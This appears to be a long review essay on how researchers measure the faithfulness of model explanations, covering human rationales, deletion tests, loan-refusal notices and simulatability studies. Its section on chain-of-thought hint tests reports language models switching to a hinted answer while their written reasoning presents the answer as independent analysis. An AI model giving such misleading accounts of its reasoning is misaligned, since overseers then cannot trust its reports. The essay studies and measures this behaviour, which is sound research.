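The Marlow classifier gave the right answer, but suppose another classifier wrongly labels "Spielberg's dullest film" positive because of the name. The annotators have marked "dullest" as a reason for a negative verdict. An explanation that highlights "dullest" therefore scores 1, even though the word counts against the classifier's answer. No explanation of the classifier's actual answer could score well, because the annotators never justified that answer.

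Jacovi and Goldberg bar gold labels mainly because an evaluation should work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones. Engineers often want an explanation because a model has made a mistake. Yang and colleagues warn against discarding explanations that conflict with what people already know. A medical model might have picked up a sign of disease that doctors have not yet recognised, and an explanation that revealed this sign would score badly when compared with doctors' rationales.

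Some researchers avoid the mismatch by leaving out wrong answers. Brandl and Eberle, who used film reviews and news articles about forced labour, asked language models for highlights only after a correct answer. This makes the comparison coherent, and they present it as a measure of plausibility. But the filter can remove many cases. The four models' classification scores on one indicator of forced labour ranged from 0.25 to 0.57 out of 1. The filter also doesn't remove shortcuts, since the Marlow classifier would pass it. Wang and Culotta note that a shortcut often doesn't reduce accuracy, because the test data contain the same coincidences as the training data.

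Gold labels can also be used in a test that only deletes words, because researchers have to choose which answer's probability to track. DeYoung and colleagues track the probability of the answer the model gave. If they tracked the correct answer's probability instead, they would be testing the explanation against a decision the model didn't make whenever the model was wrong.

The ban on gold labels is too broad if it covers every use of them. Once researchers have measured faithfulness by other means, they can use gold labels to sort the results and find out, for example, whether explanations are less faithful when the model is wrong. This uses the labels to judge only the model's answers. It is a mistake to treat a wrong answer as evidence of a bad explanation, as annotators of chains of thought may also do.

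### Training models to agree with people

Explanation-guided learning uses human rationales during training to encourage the model to rely on the right evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this works. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained image classifiers to recognise ten kinds of item. They also added a shortcut, which was either a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They used the outline of the clothing in place of a human rationale.

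The researchers compared two ways of using this outline. One changed what the classifier saw, for instance by adding training images that showed only the clothing. The other left the images alone and penalised the classifier when its heat-map strayed outside the outline or failed to match it. They then measured four things:

- Robustness was accuracy on new images in which the shortcut appeared at random.
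- Reliance was accuracy on the clothing alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone.
- Plausibility was the share of the heat-map's total score that fell on the clothing, $\sum_{i \in H} |s_i| \, / \, \sum_i |s_i|$, where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$.
- Fidelity, the paper's word for faithfulness, was how much sooner the classifier changed its answer when the researchers removed high-scoring pixels first than when they removed low-scoring ones first.

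Penalising the heat-maps raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but raised plausibility less. Dembinsky and colleagues had set the strength of each method to maximise this accuracy, so the experiment would probably have shown a larger effect of the heat-map penalties on robustness if there were one.

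Fidelity sometimes fell when other measures improved. When the background matched the answer in 95% of the training images, training on the clothing alone made the classifier more robust and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. When the coloured square matched the answer in 95% of the images, combining all the training methods improved robustness, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. The researchers suggest that training shifted the heat-maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the classifier's behaviour. Before this training, a heat-map that highlighted the square could be faithful, because the classifier was using the square.

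The study is limited because its images are artificial, fidelity scores were often high to begin with, and removing pixels tests only one kind of sensitivity. The outline is also a flawed measure for the tinted images, because the tint covers the clothing too. A heat-map that falls entirely on the clothing would get a perfect plausibility score even if the classifier were responding only to the colour. Dembinsky and colleagues do not reject explanation-guided learning, but they conclude that agreement with a rationale does not show that it has succeeded, because training can improve that agreement without producing the intended change in the model.

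### What human rationales can show

Overlap makes more sense as evidence about the quality of a model's reasoning. If a deletion test has already shown that the Marlow classifier relies on the director's name, the lack of overlap with the human rationale shows that the classifier judges reviews for a reason people would reject.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, provide the best evidence for this use. Their models answered questions about pictures, and the explanations scored regions of each picture by importance. The researchers sorted about 4 million predictions by how faithful the explanations were on deletion tests. Among the most faithful explanations, the estimated chance that the answer was right rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had almost no relation to correctness.

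This use assumes, as Ying and colleagues state, that the explanation is faithful. It also assumes that the rationale covers the acceptable ways of doing the task, which was fairly safe in their analysis because the pictures were computer-generated and came with exact outlines of the relevant objects. Rationales that people mark by hand are less reliable. The benefit also seems to be confined to single predictions. When the researchers forecast how well whole models would do on unfamiliar data, accuracy on familiar data correlated at 0.863 with performance on the unfamiliar data, and adding the plausibility and faithfulness scores gave 0.861.

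Some readers mainly want to find the relevant evidence in a text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) argues that an explanation's similarity to human rationales can be desirable even if the explanation does not fully match the network's reasoning. That is reasonable for someone looking for the sentence in a long report that supports a diagnosis, provided that the annotators chose good evidence and the reader does not take the highlight as an account of the model's reasoning. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) assumes that experts' rationales for where a cancer began are convincing, and tests separately whether a model reaches the same prediction from those words alone.

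Overlap with a human rationale could count as evidence of faithfulness if researchers already knew that the model solved the task as people do, because a complete rationale would then describe the model's reasons too. But human rationales are often incomplete, because annotators may stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. For example, a review might call a film "dull", "slow" and "lifeless", and the annotators might mark only the first two words. A model that relies only on "lifeless" is reasoning much as they did, but a faithful explanation of it would score 0.

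High accuracy does not prove that a model reasons as people do. In the clothing experiment, stronger shortcuts made the untreated classifier more accurate on test images that contained the same shortcut, and less accurate once the shortcut appeared at random. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need evidence of the model's actual reasons, which they can get by building the model to follow a known rule or by running experiments on it. They can then compare the explanation with that evidence instead of with the annotators' marks.

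## Automatic tests and the human choices inside them

Researchers who follow the exclusion rule usually replace human raters with experiments on the model. They change something, most often the input, and compare the model's response with the one they would expect if the explanation were faithful. A computer takes the measurements, but people decide what to change, which responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine them into a score. These decisions can determine which of two explanations is rated more faithful.

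### Deletion tests

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two widely used deletion tests alongside their overlap scores. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its own answer for the input $x$. For a highlight $R$, let $x^R$ be the input with only the highlighted words left in, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with those words taken out. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

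Sufficiency is how much the model's predicted probability drops when only the highlight is kept, so lower values are better. Comprehensiveness is how much it drops when the highlight is removed, so higher values are better.

Suppose a classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.9 if a review contains "good" or "great", and 0.5 otherwise. The review is "A good film with a great cast".

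| Highlight | Output from the highlight alone | Output without the highlight | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| good, great | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The highlight "good" gets the best possible result for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the word is enough to produce the answer, but the classifier would give the same answer without it. "Good" does no better on comprehensiveness than "film", which the classifier ignores.

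Highlighting the whole review would also give 0 and 0.4, the best score on both tests, so researchers have to limit a highlight's length. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the results over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

Feature attribution gives every word a number, which allows a more demanding test. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed *infidelity* in 2019:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(\Delta(I) - \textstyle\sum_j \phi_j I_j\big)^2\Big], \qquad \Delta(I) = s(x) - s(x - I)$$

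Here $\phi_j$ is the importance score of word $j$, $I$ is a random change to the input, and $\mu$ is the distribution the researcher draws the changes from. The change lowers the output by $\Delta(I)$. If the changes are deletions, $\sum_j \phi_j I_j$ is the sum of the deleted words' scores. Infidelity is the average squared difference between this sum and $\Delta(I)$, so lower values are better.

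Suppose the researcher deletes either "good" or "great" from the review, but never both. The output stays at 0.9 each time, so the attribution with the lowest infidelity gives both words a score of 0, even though they are the only words the classifier uses. If the researcher also deletes the two words together, the output falls by 0.4. No attribution can then be exact, because the single deletions require both scores to be 0 and the joint deletion requires them to add up to 0.4. If all three deletions are equally likely, the attribution with the lowest infidelity gives each word about 0.13. The choice of $\mu$ therefore affects whether the two words appear unimportant or moderately important.

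*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the three tests can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest. Its artificial model has four input features and outputs 20 for the complete input. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest scores in an explanation.

| Importance scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
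|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, far more than removing any other single feature. Yet the explanation that scores best on sufficiency and the one that scores best on comprehensiveness both leave feature 1 out of their top two. Such conflicts also occur outside constructed examples. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found that faithfulness measures disagreed with one another when applied to classifiers of tabular data.

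### The assumptions beneath the tests

In their survey of existing tests, Jacovi and Goldberg found three underlying assumptions, which they set out without necessarily endorsing them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their predictions are the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied on this when they trained one model to copy another's predictions with different attention weights. But the assumption can fail. One program might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table, and they would always give the same answers. Faithful explanations of the two programs should differ, but a method that produced them would fail the test.

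The same assumption also implies that models with different predictions reason differently, so their explanations should differ too. Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which introduced the weight-randomisation check. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and regenerated the heat-map after each step. A heat-map that hardly changes cannot depend on what the classifier learned in the randomised layers. Some popular methods failed the check, and their heat-maps still traced the outlines of objects in the picture. These heat-maps looked sensible, and the paper warned against relying on visual assessment alone.

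The check can only expose bad methods. A method that produced random heat-maps would pass it, since its output would change every time. People also have to decide how to measure the similarity of two heat-maps and how much similarity is too much.

The *prediction assumption* is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. In one such test, researchers shift every input by a constant amount that leaves the decision unchanged and check whether the explanation changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests are better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, because a proof would require checking an enormous number of inputs. They add that tests based on small changes to the input are hard to apply to text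 because it consists of separate words.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as similar. "A good film" and "A great film" are similar reviews, and the classifier in the example gives them the same output. A faithful highlight would mark "good" in one and "great" in the other. These two highlights are different explanations if the researcher compares words, but the same explanation if the researcher compares positions.

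The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg present it as the basis for heat-maps and for tests that delete the words a heat-map marks. An input that contains both "good" and "great" violates the assumption, because the effect of deleting one word depends on whether the other is still there.

Deletion tests also rely on a model responding to a text with words removed much as it responds to a normal one. "Good great" is not a sentence, and a model trained on whole reviews may respond to the strangeness of the input as well as to the missing words. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. This is possible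 because the scores depend on how the model responds to texts with words removed, and a developer can change those responses without changing the model's other behaviour. A high score therefore need not mean that the explanations describe how the model handles the inputs people care about.

### A definite claim to test

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test into three parts. The *comparisons* are the changed inputs researchers run the model on. The *assessment* is the rule for deciding how far each response favours the explanation. The *aggregation* combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight existing tests in this form, including the three above, and showed that each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

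Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, the input without the highlight. The assessment is the fall in the model's output, and there is nothing to combine. *Faithfulness correlation* uses many comparisons. Researchers repeatedly remove a fixed number of randomly chosen features, record the fall in the output and the sum of the removed features' importance scores, and then compute the correlation between the two.

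A small difference in how a test scores a highlight can reverse the verdict. Suppose deleting a highlighted word raises the probability of the model's answer from 0.7 to 0.9. Comprehensiveness is then −0.2, which counts against the highlight. Another of the eight tests perturbs the top-ranked features and treats a change in either direction as a sign of importance, so a change of 0.2 counts in the highlight's favour. The word does affect the model, but by making its answer less likely. Whether the highlight is accurate depends on whether it is meant to show influential words or supporting ones.

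Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but accuracy can't be judged without a definite claim, and a highlight or a list of scores doesn't include one. A highlight could mean that the model's answer depends on the marked words, or that those words are enough to support it. In the review of the film with the great cast, the highlight "good" is false under one meaning and true under the other. More careful measurement could not show which meaning is right, since both measurements are already exact. Readers may also have a third meaning in mind, because they bring their own expectations to a highlight.

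The paper distinguishes this kind of disagreement from two others, in which researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or agree on what to measure and differ only in how well they measure it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight tests share one idea of faithfulness, because they all judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and changed inputs.

This agreement partly reflects which tests they considered. Their scheme includes only tests that keep the model fixed and compare its outputs, and leaves out those that retrain the model or change its internal workings. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the internal computation would find all eight tests inadequate, since none could tell the two multiplication programs apart. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this other view is possible and limit their conclusion to feature attribution and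 highlights. For those kinds of explanation their case is convincing, because the tests reverse one another's rankings even when every output is known exactly.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

If the general idea of faithfulness does not determine which test to use, the situation in which people use the explanation may help. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. Each notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so an unfaithful notice would break the rules. But the rules do not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons, and lenders do not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

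In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related pieces of information into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. The method switches the factors one by one from the reference values to the applicant's, in every possible order. A factor's contribution is the average change in the risk score when that factor switches. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

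One human choice here is the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers discussed several options, but their illustration used a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it is supposed to help applicants see where they fell short. If the reference profile's income is well above the approval standard, an applicant whose income is just above that standard might read that low income was a principal reason for the refusal.

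It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Wells Fargo method splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, because each switches last in half of the orders and the one that switches last gets all 4 points. Suppose the notice has room for two reasons. The table compares three possible notices by the method's own contributions, by the points removed when both named factors return to their reference values (as in comprehensiveness), and by the points left when only the named factors keep the applicant's values (as in sufficiency).

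| Factors named in the notice | Sum of contributions | Points removed without them | Points left with them alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| late payments, high use of credit | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| short history, high use of credit | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the Wells Fargo method, the notice lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting the use-of-credit entry alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of those would. If that entry were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice that included use of credit would rate higher on comprehensiveness.

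Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone doesn't always work. Suppose the lender adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. The review with "good" and "great" has the same structure.

Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open. The purpose of the notices is a good reason to choose a reference profile near the threshold, but it supports conflicting ways of dividing a joint effect. A lender still has to choose one, and the choice changes what the applicant reads.

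### Whether a chain of thought admits using a hint

Researchers often use *hint tests* to evaluate chains of thought. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they infer that the hint influenced it, and they check whether the chain of thought contains an acknowledgement of this. Comparing the two answers is enough to detect the switch, but a person or a program has to decide whether the text counts as an acknowledgement.

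Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much that decision matters. The data came from twelve publicly available models answering 498 multiple-choice questions with five kinds of hint. The models had switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young classified every one of these in three ways:

- A word search looked for 38 patterns of text, such as "the professor suggested".
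- A combined method used the word search first and passed any chain without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote.
- A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer or had only come up in passing.

The word search counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful, the combined method 82.6% and Claude 69.7%. The combined method and Claude differed most when the hint appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion, with the combined method counting 97.3% of those chains as faithful and Claude 53.9%. Only the combined method found an acknowledgement in 883 of these cases, and only Claude did in 2, a split too lopsided to come from random errors.

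Young gives an example of the kind of text that the word search and Claude classified differently. A model writes that the professor suggested B, and then that "After careful analysis" it also arrives at B. The word search marks the chain as faithful because the chain mentions the hint. Claude marks it as unfaithful because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Young considers both readings defensible. But if the model switched to B because of the hint, Claude's reading is closer to the usual definition of faithfulness, since the chain mentions the professor but misrepresents the professor's influence.

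The choice also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the combined method and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the combined method and 74.8% under Claude. An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported 39%, though with a different version of the model and different instructions for the judge.

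Young had no human labels, so the study cannot show which method comes closest to what a careful reader would decide. It does show that automated reading still depends on human choices, because someone had to write the 38 patterns and Claude's instructions for what to count as an acknowledgement.

Checking whether a text acknowledges a known hint is easier than working out from the text what influenced the model, because the influence is already known from the experiment and the reader only has to compare it with the text. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks in which the chain of thought omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Human reviewers and language models often did no better than chance on them.

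The same comparison appears in other tests of written explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness by the difference between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and those that actually were. Experiments can identify the influential concepts, but working out what an explanation implies requires interpretation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the absence of hint words does not by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful. They recommend combining hint tests with others, including tests that damage the chain and measure the effect on the answer.

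### Whether choosing a test breaks the rule

Under the narrow reading of the exclusion rule, researchers may choose a test, because someone who chooses comprehensiveness has not yet judged any explanation.

Taken literally, the broad reading would make evaluation impossible, because nobody could decide what to delete, which response to count as favourable or what a chain of thought must contain to acknowledge a hint. Anyone who cites the rule to support automatic tests therefore has to exempt these decisions.

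The exemption is reasonable because a choice of test applies equally to every explanation in the study, whereas a rater can be swayed by how appealing each one is. Researchers can also publish the choice in full, so that others can rerun the experiment with a different one and see whether the result holds. A rater's sense that an explanation seems true is much harder to inspect.

But a plausible explanation can still influence the choice of test. A researcher who looks at the highlights first and likes the one that marks "good" could report its perfect sufficiency and leave out its comprehensiveness of 0. Every published number would be correct and no one would have rated the explanation, but the researcher's opinion of it would still have decided the outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep this influence out of evaluation.

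Researchers' expectations about how a model *should* work can enter a test in the same way. A researcher who assumes that only meaningful words matter might never delete the message headers from a newsgroup post. The test would then not reveal that the classifier in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues relied on words such as "Posting" and "Re".

Researchers can reduce both risks by stating what they take the explanation to claim, fixing the test before they see any explanations, and reporting how the result changes under other reasonable tests. Young recommends similar precautions for chains of thought, including publishing the full instructions given to any judging model, using at least two classification methods, and reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single figure.

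### Testing the tests

Researchers can also check a test by applying it to cases in which they already know the right verdict. They build a model or an example so that the real cause of the output is known in advance, and see whether the test prefers the explanation that names that cause. This is constructed ground truth. (Another option is to compare a test with people's verdicts, as *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) does for a score based on removing steps.)

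Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used this approach for explanations in words. They edited a language model's factual knowledge in two ways, so that both versions would give the same answer for different reasons. A model edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, and so should a model edited to treat London as the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second.

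They gave each test both explanations and recorded how often it scored the faithful one higher. With $Z$ as the set of pairs, $u$ as the faithful explanation in a pair and $v$ as the unfaithful one, a test $F$ has a *diagnosticity* of

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(u,v) \in Z} d(u,v), \qquad d(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(u) > F(v) \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(u) = F(v) \\ 0 & \text{if } F(u) < F(v) \end{cases}$$

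A test that gave random scores would get about 0.5.

The study covered two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. Most of the tests damaged the chain of thought and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. *Early answering* cut the chain short, *adding mistakes* inserted errors, and *filler tokens* replaced the text with dots. *Paraphrasing* reworded the chain, and a fall in this test counted against the explanation because wording alone should not matter. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes truncating, corrupting and paraphrasing a chain as a causal approach to faithfulness, in contrast to checking whether the chain mentions a hint.

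The study also included CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. Simulatability, with a smaller language model as the observer, scored between 0.499 and 0.512 throughout, no better than chance. The results for the tests applied to chains of thought were more varied:

| Test | Facts (Qwen / Gemma) | Analogies (Qwen / Gemma) | Counting (Qwen / Gemma) | Several steps (Qwen / Gemma) |
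|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

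The filler tokens test was the only one that did significantly better than chance on every task with both models. In some settings, several other tests gave the higher score to the unfaithful explanation more often than to the faithful one. Paraphrasing, for example, did worse than chance when used to compare explanations of how Gemma counts objects.

Small design choices made a large difference. On the fact-checking task with Qwen, the filler-tokens test scored 0.828 when it measured the change in the answer's probability, but 0.500 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava chose not to count a rise in probability after damage to the chain as a sign of faithfulness, and they note that this choice significantly affects the results. On most tasks, using one set of three dots as filler for the whole explanation worked better than using three dots for every character.

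The ground truth is less certain for some tasks. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt, but such a statement may have no effect on a model. They checked this by measuring which explanation each edited model predicted better, which should be the faithful one. It was in nearly all the fact-checking cases but in less than half of the analogy cases, perhaps because the models had already learned the capital cities too firmly. The analogy scores are therefore weak evidence about the tests. They include the most extreme result in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.318 for one model and 0.939 for the other.

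The study's unfaithful explanations may also be unusually easy to catch, because most of them contradict the edited facts. The explanation that cites London, for example, conflicts with what a model has just read about Berlin. Outside such experiments, an unfaithful explanation often cites something true that the model did not use, such as the adjectives in a film review when the classifier relied on the director's name. A test could do well by detecting contradictions and still miss these cases.

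In this method, people choose the false facts, decide what follows from them, and write or check the explanations that count as faithful. For questions that need several steps, Zaman and Srivastava had another language model write the altered facts and the explanations, then verified them by hand. Their verdicts on which explanation is faithful are much like gold labels, except that they concern the tested model's reasons rather than the correct answer to the question.

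Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that "we cannot obtain supervision for this problem", meaning that people can neither rate faithfulness nor supply correct verdicts on it. This is broadly right for an ordinary model. But if researchers have edited a model so that it acts on reasons they chose, and the edit worked, they can supply those verdicts.

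## Asking people to predict what the model will do

Researchers rarely know an ordinary model's reasons, but they can always find out its outputs by running it. They can therefore give people an explanation, ask them to predict what the model will do, and check the predictions against what it does. This is the strongest case for letting people take part in a test of faithfulness, because participants use the explanation to make predictions and never give an opinion of it. A participant who trusts a false explanation will tend to predict badly.

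Jacovi and Goldberg include this method in their survey because, under the model assumption, an explanation is unfaithful if it "results in different decisions than the model it interprets". When the explanation is a small decision tree, researchers can run the tree and the model on the same inputs and count how often the two agree, a score they call fidelity. They can't run a heat-map or a paragraph of text, so they ask people to predict the model's decisions from it.

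Goldberg later relied on the same principle in the study by Levy and colleagues, where the model's behaviour supplied the correct answers.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts the output for a changed version of the input.

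The classifier that relies on the director's name shows what counterfactual simulation can detect. It labelled "Marlow's latest is dull and slow" negative. Suppose one group of participants reads the true explanation, that the name decided the label, and another reads the false one, that "dull" and "slow" did. Both groups then predict the labels of three changed reviews.

| Changed review | Classifier's label | Prediction from the name | Prediction from the adjectives |
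|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow's newest is dull and slow | negative | negative | negative |
| Marlow's latest is bright and quick | negative | negative | positive |
| Reed's latest is dull and slow | positive | positive | negative |

The true explanation leads people to three correct predictions and the false one to one, although the false one matches the human rationale perfectly. People with no explanation would probably go by the adjectives and also get one right.

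Such a test is easy to run badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine four precautions. One was to test people on inputs whose explanations they had not seen, because an explanation can reveal the model's answer. LIME's display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability.

Less obvious leaks are also possible. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined heat-map marks punctuation whenever the model is wrong. Participants who saw it during a forward test could judge each film review themselves, give the opposite label whenever punctuation was marked, and predict the model perfectly from an entirely false explanation. Without heat-maps, they could not tell which new reviews the model would get wrong.

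Hase and Bansal also measured how well people predicted the model's behaviour after seeing the same examples without explanations. People learn something about a model from examples alone, so only the improvement over this baseline can be evidence for an explanation.

They also balanced the test items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. If a model is right about 80% of reviews, a participant who ignores the explanation and always gives the true label will score 80%. On a balanced set, the same strategy scores 50%. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a predictor must correctly predict at least 40% of the model's errors to score 70% on a balanced set.

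Finally, participants had to make a prediction for every item. If they had been allowed to skip items, a method whose explanations covered only a few unusual inputs might have scored well on those alone.

### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course, and collected 2,166 predictions about two models. One model labelled film reviews positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

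The students tested five kinds of explanation. LIME gave importance scores. *Anchor* gave a rule under which the model's answer would very probably stay the same. *Prototype* showed the most similar known example and the words or facts that made it similar. *Decision boundary* showed a series of small edits that eventually reversed the model's answer. *Composite* combined the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's response to altered inputs, first without explanations and then with explanations of its response to the original inputs. Half of the alterations changed the model's answer.

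The table shows how much students' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns of figures divide the responses by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 11.25* | 5.70 | 5.25 |
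| Anchor | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
| Prototype | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | 9.53* |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| Composite | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

Only LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) gave significant results. Even these are uncertain. The 95% interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points. The table also contains 20 comparisons, so about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance if no method helped. The study is better evidence that explanations can easily fail to help than that these two methods work.

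Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it revealed the reasons behind the model's answer. The exclusion rule forbids this kind of judgement on any reading, and the ratings did not predict whether students would correctly predict the model's answers. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for income records. Composite had the second-highest average rating on both kinds of data but did not clearly improve students' predictions. The accuracy ranges leave room for a modest relationship, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge, but a researcher who relied on the ratings would have had little reason to expect them to identify the explanations that helped.

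Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised this design for having the same students always predict first without explanations and then with them, since practice could account for part of any gain. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and used separate groups for those with and without explanations. They did not reveal the true labels, and they removed the explanations before the test. Another group saw heat-maps that marked whatever stood out visually in a picture, whether or not the classifier used it. If these had helped, the benefit could not have come from information about the classifier.

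One of their classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third session, people predicted its answers correctly 62.9% of the time without explanations, 61.4% after training with the uninformative heat-maps, and 84.1% after training with Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method. This is good evidence that the Grad-CAM heat-maps carried information about the classifier, especially as few people would expect it to ignore the animal. On everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, none of the six methods tested improved predictions overall. Automatic faithfulness scores did not reveal which methods would help.

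### Explanations in words

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers yes to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers no, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct.

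In one of their real cases, GPT-4, then a leading language model, answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no.

For each explanation $e$, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. Let $C^*$ be the set of those questions whose answers people could infer from the explanation. For a question $x'$ in this set, $h_e(x')$ is the answer people infer and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. Then

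$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = o_{x'}]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If people can infer answers to eight of ten questions and the model's answers match six of those, precision is 6/8, or 0.75.

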